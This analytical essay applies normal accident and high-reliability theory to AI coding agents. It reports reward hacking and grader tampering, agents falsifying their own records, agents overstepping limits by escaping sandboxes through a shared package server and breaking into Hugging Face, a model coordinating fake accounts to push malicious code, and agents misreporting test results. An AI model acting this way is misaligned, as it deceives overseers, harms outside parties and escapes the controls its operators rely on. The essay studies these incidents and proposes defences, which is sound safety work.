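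In a component failure accident, one part fails and causes further failures along predictable paths. In a system accident, two or more failures, which may be small, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Perrow also called these "normal accidents" because they are inevitable in the system, not because they are common. He thought component failure accidents were far more frequent and could be prevented.

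Unlikely combinations of faults occur because so many combinations are possible. Suppose a system has 100 parts, and each is faulty on one day in 100, independently of the others. The chance that four particular parts are all faulty on the same day is one in 100 million, which an engineer could reasonably ignore. But there are about 3.9 million ways to choose four parts from 100, so at least four parts will be faulty on about 1.8 percent of days, or about once every eight weeks. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but no designer can check millions of them to find the harmful ones.

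### Three Mile Island

Perrow's model case began with a minor plumbing fault. Moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system, as Downer (2010) recounts in *Anatomy of a Disaster*. Backup valves should have made up for this, but they were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the warning light. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, while another light misled the operators about its position. (Downer has the valve failing to open, but the fault was that it failed to close.)

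Operators could easily have handled any of the four failures separately, and three of them had happened before. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, which made the accident worse. About two hours passed before a new arrival saw what was wrong, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

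### Safeguards that add connections

Perrow argued that every safeguard, including the backup or alarm people naturally add after such an accident, is also a part that can fail and interact with the others. In the example above, adding one part to the 100 creates 161,700 new combinations of four. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partially melted after a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). Perrow notes that tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

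Backups can also make people overconfident. NASA's decision to launch Challenger relied partly on each joint having a second O-ring in case the first failed. But the failure of the first ring caused the second to fail too. Two safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will both fail only one time in 10,000 if they are independent. But if the first one's failure always causes the second to fail, the second adds no protection.

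Perrow also saw a dilemma about who should make decisions in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Because its parts can interact unexpectedly, the people closest to them need freedom to act, as they have the best chance of understanding what is happening. But events also move quickly, which calls for an immediate, coordinated response from those at the top, who alone can see the whole system. Perrow doubted that any organisation could provide both local discretion and central control at once.

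Agents make this dilemma harder. An agent that meets a strange error is often well placed to investigate it, but it sees only its own run. If the agent repairs something that other runs share, it can affect work it does not know about.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, with Dulac and other colleagues, describes a partial solution in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but this authority only covers moves towards a safe state. Similarly, an agent could be allowed to stop its own run but not to change shared equipment. This works only if stopping is safe. Pilots who abandoned landings at busy airports have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

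### One server for many runs

Perrow's summary lists software failures among the possible new sources of system accidents, and in 2018 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied the theory to AI in a paper on regulating "normal AI accidents". The events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 offer a much more detailed case.

Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes installed software through the internal package server that they later took over. OpenAI had set up the server so that the agents would not contact public package sites directly. This made installation more reliable and reduced the agents' contact with the outside world, so the server was partly a safeguard.

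The server also connected runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, because agents could use the shared login to leave files there for one another. Connecting 100 runs to one server requires 100 connections, but it allows any of 4,950 pairs of runs to exchange messages.

The package server was also a way out of the sandboxes, because it had to reach places they could not in order to fetch packages. On 9 July an agent tried to contact the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls stopped it. The agent then got out by exploiting the package server, because the controls did not cover requests that the server made on an agent's behalf.

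Because every run relied on the server, a problem there could affect all of them. The outage of 4 July, for example, affected every run that needed packages. An agent that gained administrator control of the server in one run could also change what other runs received. In July one agent replaced the server's stored copy of a trusted test environment with its own version. Any later run that requested the trusted copy could have received and started the agent's version instead, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

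Removing the shared login did not remove the connection, because parts of the rebuilt server remained readable without any login.

### Does the case meet Perrow's definition?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that misled other agents. That sounds like a normal accident. The table compares the case with some features that Perrow associated with complexity and tight coupling.

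| Property | Feature | OpenAI's research environment |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | One part serves many others | Many runs shared a server and a login |
| Complexity | Staff have only indirect information | Responders saw network scanning and an outage before they found the takeover |
| Complexity | Staff do not fully understand the system | Leaders of incident response did not appreciate the message board |
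| Tight coupling | Processes cannot wait | Mostly absent: staff could pause a test |
| Tight coupling | Substitutes are scarce | Mostly absent: staff had a rebuilt server running within a day |
| Tight coupling | One event quickly triggers the next | Present from 11 July: agents went from one machine to several clusters in under 13 hours |

The environment was complex, but for most of the period it was loosely coupled. Operators at Three Mile Island had a couple of hours to understand a reactor they could not simply pause. OpenAI had about two weeks between the first takeover of the server and the break-in at Hugging Face, and would have lost only some research time by stopping the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

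The warnings were also clearer than those before the normal accidents Perrow describes. Downer explains that nobody can predict a normal accident, because the small faults that cause it, such as a blocked filter, look like the many harmless irregularities of any working system. An agent with administrator control of a shared server does not look harmless, and staff had found the takeover before they resumed the tests.

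Chance also played a smaller part than in the arithmetic above, where faults coincide by accident. Agents that search for a way past an obstacle can find a rare combination of weaknesses and deliberately bring it about. OpenAI now assumes that such agents may find and exploit even a single misconfiguration. This searching makes the danger greater than Perrow's theory would suggest, but for a different reason from the one he gave.

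The case is therefore better read as ordinary failures of design and response in a complex system. Giving many runs one login that could write files was a design mistake, and letting the June test continue was a mistake in the response. Perrow's ideas explain well why a package server could become a message board without anyone planning it, but they do not imply that the break-in was inevitable.

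### Automation that hides faults in other automation

Flight decks have had many automatic systems working side by side for decades. In 2025 Rayo and colleagues re-examined eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how the automation helped or hindered the crew. *Risks Out-of-Control* (Woods, 2025) lists their findings. One automatic system can hide that another is malfunctioning or wrongly set up. If it also compensates for the problem, it can put the aircraft into an unusual state that makes it even harder for the crew to recover.

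If an engine on one side gradually loses power, the autopilot holds the aircraft on course by moving the controls further and further. The flight feels steady, so the crew has little reason to look for a problem. When the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, the crew suddenly has to control an aircraft that is already far from its normal condition. The re-analysis found that difficulties in managing automation can lead to large, late transfers of control like this one.

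The investigators also found that complex automation can hide connections between supposed backups, so that a single failure defeats them all. OpenAI's package server had a similar effect on runs that were supposed to be isolated.

An agent that silently repairs its environment could hide a fault in the same way as the autopilot. Even if the repair breaks no rule, it can do more harm than the original fault. Suppose a reporting program can't reach its usual database, and an agent redirects it to an older copy. The reports still arrive on time, but the copy is further out of date every day. Staff may discover the fault only when someone acts on the old figures, and by then they may have weeks of reports to correct. If the program had stopped, they would have lost one report and known where to look.

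This analogy is not evidence about agents. Rayo and colleagues studied cases in which something had gone wrong, so their findings can't show how often one automatic system safely makes up for another. Most flights on which that happened would not have been investigated. Unlike a conventional autopilot, a coding agent can also describe in plain language what it changed, though whether it does depends on its training and instructions.

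### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, started from the more hopeful observation that some hazardous organisations have very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and called them high reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features these organisations are thought to share, such as independent channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a problem, and learning from near misses. Later work added a preoccupation with failure, which means treating small anomalies as signs of a larger problem.

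On this view, the events at OpenAI look avoidable. The message board that the team saw in May was an anomaly, and an organisation preoccupied with failure would have asked why a package server contained messages.

Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. *The limits of safety* (1993) concludes that backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. Sagan found that the organisations often failed to learn because groups within them were protecting their own interests. But as Leveson and colleagues point out, no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, so readers can take Sagan's cases as evidence of either luck or strong defences. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments between the two schools have hardly changed.

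Part of the difficulty is that neither school defines its subject clearly. One early definition counts an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any surviving organisation would meet this definition. Anthropic's security testing might meet it too, even though models entered real companies' systems in some runs.

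High reliability researchers also chose organisations for their good records, so their studies don't show that the practices they found caused those records. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control use stable, well-understood technology, and in peacetime they can usually delay a flight when conditions are poor. An AI company changes its models every few months, does not fully understand them, and competes on speed. Practices that work on a carrier may still help such a company, but the carrier's record is weak evidence that they would be enough.

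Perrow's categories have similar problems. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents, has poorly defined concepts, and offers little guidance for policy. Perrow accepted that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each.

*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) suggests that even Three Mile Island, the model case, may not have been a normal accident. In Perrow's ideal system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, yet he also wrote that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. Perrow could reply that the plant would eventually have had such an accident anyway, but one accident can't establish that.

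Leveson and colleagues add that the theory predicts accident rates badly. Perrow rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but airlines have very few accidents, while mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged some systems' complexity partly from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular. He also rated whole industries, although engineers can build loosely coupled versions of many systems. A rating by industry would group OpenAI with the research firms that Perrow placed beside universities as complex but loosely coupled. Nobody could have predicted from that rating how fast events could move once agents had a route to the internet.

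According to Leveson and colleagues, both schools also assume that accidents begin with a failed part. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as specified. Its legs produced a brief, expected signal as they unfolded, and the software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The first message board at OpenAI arose in much the same way, on a server that was storing files as intended. Checking each part for faults would have missed the problem, because the danger came from what the parts allowed in combination.

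Designers can often reduce that danger by removing connections instead of adding safeguards. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. Perrow agreed that such rules had loosened the coupling. Removing connections usually reduces efficiency, since aircraft flying closer together would use the airspace more fully. OpenAI accepted a similar loss after the July events, when it removed the package server from its research environment.

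## Where agents differ from human workers

The differences between agents and people affect which lessons from human work apply to agents. Removing a dangerous connection protects a system regardless of who might misuse it, but many other remedies depend on the worker. A hospital can appeal to a nurse's sense of duty or pair a newcomer with someone experienced, and neither measure has an obvious counterpart for an agent.

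| | Human worker | Coding agent | Effect on crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Concern for patients or customers, pay, pride in coping | Tendencies from training, which often rewarded finished tasks | More likely where a grader checks only the result |
| Fear of harm or blame | Injury, dismissal, shame | Nothing comparable that anyone has shown | More likely |
| Professional norms | Learned over years and enforced by colleagues | Learned from text and training, applied unevenly | More likely |
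| Knowledge of the wider system | Knows this workplace and its people | Knows much about software in general, little about this site | More likely |
| Fatigue | Cuts corners when tired, but also gives up | Does not tire, though long runs can cause lapses | Less likely on routine work, more likely on impossible tasks |
| Speed | Often minutes or hours between steps | Often seconds | No more likely at each step, but more crossings before anyone intervenes |
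| Identical copies | None | Sometimes thousands at once | More crossings in total |
| Memory | Remembers shortcuts and reprimands | Often starts afresh | Less likely to become a habit, more likely to recur after a correction |
| Asking a colleague | Usually possible | Often nobody, or only other agents | More likely |

No experiment has varied these properties one at a time, so most entries in the last column are judgements. Fear of blame may matter less than it seems, since supervision and punishment predicted violations poorly among the North Sea operators. Fatigue may lead a nurse to skip a scan, but it also makes people abandon a hopeless job. OpenAI's August report, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026), describes the agents' reluctance to give up as a key driver of their behaviour in July.

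### A workplace full of copies

The best evidence on several of these differences comes from METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 records of individual runs, which included the agents' reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

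The message board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same package server and left a message there asking for ideas. A blocked nurse might also ask a colleague, but the agent could reach only other agents, most of them copies of the same model facing similar tasks, and they replied with ways to cheat. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within four hours they had a method for calculating the answer to any task, according to Redwood Research's summary of the joint investigation, so a supervisor who checked on them once a day would have missed all of this.

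Using copies of one model also reduces the chance that someone will object. Suppose 700 people learn of a plan to break into a company, and each has only a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99 to the power of 700, or less than one in 1,000. Copies' decisions are not independent, because whatever makes one copy unlikely to report the plan also affects the others. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Copies can still behave differently, as when one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

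Agents overcame their lack of memory by leaving notes. The agent that founded the board was running low on its computing budget when a newer agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent its findings to the newer agent, which went on to direct hundreds of agents. Shift workers hand over work in the same way, but this handover let one agent's search for a cheat continue past the budget limit that would otherwise have ended it.

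Some agents also took risks that would benefit only other agents. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, sometimes after other agents had pressured them. Many believed they had already lost their chance of a passing score, so a threat to end their runs would probably not have deterred them.

The agents did apply some norms. One found that it could send email from a system the agents had broken into, and considered asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. Yet the agent that vetoed it used the same name as the one that had found stolen logins for Hugging Face and worked out how to get data from its servers. People can also be strict about one rule while breaking another, but a hospital would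 expect its staff to see that the break-in was at least as serious as the email.

### Four explanations and what they predict

An agent that crosses a boundary may be attempting a well-meant workaround. In that case, it is trying to produce what the user wants and either mistakes the boundary for a fault or judges that the boundary does not apply. This explanation is the closest to the case of the nurse with the wet wristband.

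Overly literal obedience would look similar to reward hacking in many cases. An overly literal agent follows the request's wording and treats anything it does not forbid as permitted. In reward hacking, the agent tries to get a passing score, even if the result is useless to the person who set the task. Training can leave a model with this aim even when a particular run earns no reward.

An agent that deliberately deceives people does so because they would stop it if they knew what it was doing. It might be trying to protect a score or pursue some aim of its own.

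| Explanation | If someone repairs the environment | If stopping earns a reward | If the agent learns the boundary's purpose | If it believes nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meant workaround | Crossings mostly end | It stops and reports | It respects the boundary where the purpose applies | Little changes |
| Literal obedience | Crossings continue where the wording leaves gaps | It stops if the request counts stopping as an answer | Little changes unless the purpose also becomes a rule | Little changes |
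| Reward hacking | Crossings continue where they pay better than honest work | It stops if that pays more, and may invent faults | Little changes unless the score depends on it | It crosses more if it thinks the scorer can't see |
| Deliberate deception | Crossings continue if they serve its aim | It stops when that is useful, and may invent faults | It may act persuaded while people watch | It crosses more and hides less |

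Offering a reward for stopping does little to separate these explanations, because the agent might stop under any of the four. When Anthropic let its research prototype quit without penalty, the prototype quit in every replay. That is useful to a developer, but a helpful agent and a score-seeking one might both have quit. A better test would make the same offer when nothing is broken. A helpful agent would finish the task, while a score-seeking agent might claim a fault if that were easier.

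The prediction about being watched also needs care, because an agent may expect a person, a scoring program, or neither to read its record. An agent that hides its actions only from a scorer is probably protecting its score. Hiding them from people who cannot affect the score would be stronger evidence of deception for some other purpose.

### What the agents in July knew

The agents' instructions in July explicitly required them to use one specified flaw in the target program, and they would fail if they used another approach. Literal obedience therefore does not explain their cheating.

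The agents also often recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. But METR gives no rate for how often agents recognised they were out of bounds, and it checked only 10 to 30 records. These came from 285 that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they may not represent the agents that only exchanged messages.

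METR also searched all its records for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six in about 1,300, and none of them told anyone. METR did not count how often agents considered asking a person for help with a task.

A nurse in a hospital can nearly always find somebody to tell about a problem, but one agent that considered raising the alarm noted that there was no user to notify. Others decided that reporting wasn't their task, or reported to the message board instead. These agents had found several unauthorised routes onto the internet, yet METR saw none of them look for a way to reach a person. An agent that wanted to help its user and was merely stuck would have had good reason to look.

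The agents' stated motives point towards reward hacking. METR used a model to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail.

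Reward hacking does not explain why an agent would risk its own task to inform other agents, because doing so does not maximise its own score. A habit of cooperation learned in training may explain this better, since OpenAI trains its models to work together. METR did not investigate where the behaviour came from.

Deception was part of the agents' plan. They falsified their own records, tried to replace their targets with easier versions, and tried to tamper with the scoring process. One technique made a record show one command while the computer ran another. A nurse who scans a copied barcode also leaves a false record, but as a by-product of giving a patient medicine. In July the false record was the agents' main goal, because many of them had no honest result to deliver.

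Most of the deception was aimed at software. The agents often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a routine diagnostic. The agents also reasoned openly, which makes a careful plan to deceive OpenAI's staff less likely, though they might have thought nobody would read their reasoning.

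These findings are less certain because the three people reviewing the material had too much to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. Its first summary of the false diagnostic case did not make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. Any such bias would probably make the agents look better than they were, so the evidence that they knew they were crossing boundaries is stronger than the evidence that they rarely tried to deceive people.

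### Attacks when the task had a solution

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose so that they could download tools, whereas in the earlier incidents at Anthropic, a mistake had left a connection open.

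In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless, and used a second account to vouch for the first. A diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), summarises the agent's plan to wait a few minutes before posting from the second account so that the support would look independent. The agent appears to have chosen the project because it mistakenly believed the project was connected to the exercise. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

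In some runs, an error in the prompt effectively broke the task by leading the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. But AISI found that in other runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so repairing the environment would not have prevented all the crossings. A working task can still be very hard, and an agent that keeps failing may have trouble telling a hard task from a broken one.

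The rate of unsanctioned actions differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took them in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each on average. A model that took unsanctioned actions in a tenth of its runs would still have about a 39 percent chance of taking none in nine runs.

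After reading the prompt, the security writer Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had taken the rules literally and found loopholes without breaking any, like a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. AISI's prompt did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering or to use the internet only for downloads, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A person hired to test a company's security would also expect written limits on which systems to attack, but few would need to be told not to trick a stranger into running harmful code.

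A later experiment makes the literal explanation less convincing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less prominent results.

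The agent could therefore work out why the boundary mattered, and often crossed it anyway. If it had meant well, it should have stopped once it understood the reason. The result resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic found when it replayed its own incidents. People rationalise too, so an invalid excuse isn't proof of deception. The excuse may have shaped the model's decision, or the model may have made it up to justify what it would have done anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model writes that the situation is simulated.

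Evidence on the remaining prediction, about being watched, is unclear. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause is awareness, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by comparing runs that differ only in whether the agent has reason to think someone will read the record. Both versions would need to be equally convincing, which is difficult with models that often suspect a test.

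### Replies from the benign side

People who read the incidents more benignly point out that these were hacking tests with protections removed. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. Willison, a software developer, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no such filters attacked real targets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar point to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said, adding that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind an incident.

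This is a good reason not to apply the test rates to ordinary work. A developer who asks for a program to be repaired hasn't asked the model to attack anyone, and the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in July. But filters only limit what a model can do when it tries to cross a boundary. They don't explain why Mythos 5 tried so much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, since AISI had switched them off for both models.

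In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that AI companies stand to gain billions by preventing such behaviour and still have not managed it, which suggests that the problem is hard to solve. His conclusion differs from Mitchell's, but both can be right, because people made the attacks possible and the models chose unauthorised routes when those seemed useful.

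Another reply is that people also falsify records under pressure. Some nurses record medicines as given before the patient has swallowed them, and some call-centre staff fill required fields with invented data. Faking a record therefore does not require a hidden plan. People seem most likely to do it when others check the record rather than the work, and the work is slow or impossible. The agents in July believed they were in that position.

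The comparison is weaker for effort and restraint. A clerk takes a few seconds to type a false postcode, whereas the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer, and most of those on the board joined a break-in at an outside company when it seemed likely to help. Some human groups have done comparable things, but investigators would not usually describe them as well-meaning staff coping with faulty equipment.

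The benign reading therefore fits some of the evidence much better than the rest. It explains well why an agent might treat a read-only file as a settings mistake but leave it alone once told to, or search too widely for a missing document. It fits the July events poorly, because the agents knew the limit and worked to hide that they had ignored it. Reward hacking, with deception as a means, explains most of that behaviour. AISI's case lies in between, because the prompt left real gaps, but the agent deceived people, and in the simulated version the model could identify who would be harmed.

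### How much does breakage explain?

Agents can cross boundaries even when their environment isn't broken. In Qu and colleagues' scenarios, where nothing had failed, agents deleted files they should have kept. In OpenAI's training, they copied a software library when an honest solution was available. Much more serious crossings occurred in AISI's runs with solvable tasks. A workaround requires an obstacle by definition, but the obstacle can be a hard problem or a safeguard that is working properly.

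A broken environment does not always lead an agent to cross a boundary. In about a third of the runs where Jha and colleagues introduced an error, the agent did nothing of medium or high severity. When a website refused further requests, GPT-5 tried to get round the limit far more often under one harness than under another, so most of the difference came from something other than the error.

Breakage is an aggravating cause of boundary crossing, often a strong one. It removes the permitted route, gives the agent more time to search, and makes forbidden routes more attractive. How much this matters depends on the model, the harness, and whether the agent has an acceptable way to stop. If an agent strays from its task only when blocked, repairing the environment may prevent most crossings. It will prevent fewer if the agent also cheats when honest work is merely difficult.

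A broken environment in one run can also affect other runs. One agent's impossible task led to the creation of the main message board in July. After that, an agent did not need to discover a cheat for itself, because other agents were already offering one.

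## Designing tasks and environments for when things break

Developers can't easily change an agent's motives mid-task, but they can decide what it finds when something fails. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to update a dependency, which is outside software that a program relies on, from version 4.1 to version 4.2 to fix a security flaw. The agent has to get the new version from the company's package server, but the server is down.

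Suppose an agent gets a one-line request to update a library to version 4.2 and make sure the tests pass. The server that hosts the library returns only an error code, and a settings file in the project contains the server's administrator password. The agent could report the failure, but it could also log in as the administrator and restart the server, download the library from an unknown website, or change the version number and switch off the failing tests. Several changes to the task and its environment would make reporting easier and the other routes harder. The evidence for these changes comes from separate studies, none of which tested them all together.

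### Before the agent starts

The developer first checks that the task can be done. A short script requests version 4.2 from the server, and if the request fails, the run doesn't start. A similar check of British Rail's couplings would have shown that shunters could not join some wagons without breaking the rule.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check. The researchers gave 12 models 89 command-line tasks under three levels of restriction. At the strictest level, agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders, and could reach only approved websites. When the researchers replayed each task's known solution under these rules, it still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a different solution that obeyed the rules, and the remaining 7 tasks were impossible. The check also predicted where agents would struggle. Their success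 rate fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent on the 50 tasks, but from 70.3 to 54.5 percent on the 32 that needed a new solution.

The developer should check the grading too. Five of the benchmark's tests required an incidental detail, such as one exact installation folder, that the rules prohibited. On one of these tasks, agents had done the job but still failed the test. When the researchers corrected that test, the task's success rate under the strictest rules rose from 0 to 81 percent.

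Next, the request states what the agent may do and why. The agent may edit the project's code and its list of dependencies, and may use any copy of the library from the package server. It may not change the server or download the library elsewhere, because the company scans everything on the server for malicious code. Knowing the reason helps the agent judge cases the request doesn't mention. A copy that the server delivered to this machine last week has passed the scan, but a copy in a colleague's downloads folder may not have. In Alter's review of workarounds, people who did not know why a procedure existed were more likely to cause new problems by avoiding it.

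*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a more formal statement of scope, called a boundary contract. It lists the files an agent may edit, those it may only read, those the task requires it to deal with, and those it must leave alone. On 40 maintenance tasks in one company's software, an agent made 22 unneeded edits with contracts and 56 without them. The number of fully acceptable results rose from 9 without contracts to 18 with them.

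Some of this gain came from the contracts helping the agent find the right files. But in the 21 tasks where the agent's edits with and without a contract shared at least one file, unneeded edits fell from 29 to 9. The researchers ran each task only once per condition and did not run the project's full test suite, so this is early evidence.

An agent can ignore a written limit. When Lim and Neo added a rule against editing read-only files, two models stopped bypassing the protection, but Kimi K3 still bypassed it, or tried to, in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and then decided it needed a workaround.

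Rules can also conflict with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents a 278-word file of general rules. One rule required a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the safeguard although the tasks did not specify it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. A short statement written for one task is less likely than a general rulebook to contain such conflicts.

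The developer then moves the administrator's password out of the project and gives the agent a login that can only download packages. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had found a powerful token in an unrelated file. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that switching to a colleague's account "might be risky", then switched and submitted the user's work under the colleague's name. When the simulated user objected, the agent used the colleague's account again to withdraw the work.

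Dhuri's results suggest that both instructions and barriers help. In all five runs without the rules file, one agent used an access token it had found. With the file, that token never reached the service, but in one run the agent tried an administrator's token from a backup file, and a filter in front of the service blocked it. Five runs are too few to measure the file's effect. Even someone studying this problem can overlook a stray credential. Dhuri accidentally left four companies' keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed all four.

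Finally, someone should try the forbidden actions before the agent runs, to check that they are blocked. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 cases from public reports by users of coding agents. In one case, a Gemini CLI user had written rules against dangerous commands, and the program listed 14 of these rules as active. The agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work in a project). The program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for that kind of command. Trying to delete a test branch first would have exposed the fault.

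### When the server stops responding

If the server passes the first check but fails later, the error message should list the permitted next steps. It might read: "The package server is down. Retry in ten minutes or use a copy already on this machine. If neither works, stop and report what is missing."

In Davidovich and colleagues' experiment, a blocked website returned only a refusal code, and nobody had told the agents about the restrictions. Runs that hit this block did so 10.5 times on average. For all but one of the tasks that needed a blocked site, an approved site offered an equivalent, and a better message could have named it. The experiment did not test whether agents would have followed such advice. Sethi and colleagues found that a model was more honest after explicit errors, which gives some reason to expect that clearer messages would help.

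Attackers can also plant instructions in error messages, so an agent should not trust every message. In one of Yan's cases, a tool's own note included a false claim about who had changed a file and an instruction to hide this from the user. A careful agent treated the note as an attack. A sensible rule is that an agent may use an error message as a reminder of options in the original request, but not as permission for new ones.

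The agent also needs a quick way to ask a person what to do. It might ask the developer whether to wait for the server or postpone the update. Nurses often handled problems alone because their managers were unavailable, and Qu and colleagues found much less overreach in the harness that asks before continuing. But a developer who receives 40 requests a day may start approving them without reading them, just as staff at the New York switching station disabled alarms after too many false warnings.

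Having a second model review risky actions first can reduce the number of questions. OpenAI offers this in Codex, where the reviewing model either blocks the action or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary tests on runs from the July events, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. If nobody answers a question within an agreed time, the agent should stop rather than treat silence as permission.

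The request also limits further attempts, perhaps to three retries in half an hour. Agents seldom set such limits themselves. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, Davidovich and colleagues found that under the strictest rules the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, while the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent. OpenAI's agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason. A limit on the whole task would cut off agents making slow progress on a hard problem, so it is better to limit attempts at a single obstacle.

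The project must be in a known state after an agent stops. One Gemini CLI user in Yan's study typed "STOP" while the agent was making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes with a command that could destroy unsaved work, without first checking whether there was any. For the library update, the harness can give the agent a copy of the project, which the developer can discard if the update fails.

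The harness then logs the fault and sends it to whoever maintains the server. It does this automatically rather than relying on the agent to report it, because nurses seldom drew attention to the problems they met, and agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments often didn't mention what they had done about an error. An agent's report can also be unreliable even when it has done the checks it describes. In 11 of its 36 steps under Dhuri's rules file, Codex reported that all tests passed, and the tests it had written did pass, but more than half of the hidden tests failed.

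If 20 runs hit the same outage, the harness should send one report with a count of 20. This addresses the Canadian nurse's objection that staff would be overwhelmed by paperwork if they reported everything.

### How much the harness and tools matter

OpenAI's tests after the July events produced the largest effect of this kind. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym security test with the harness and standing instructions that customers use, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, attempts to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1 percent of the rate seen with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models.

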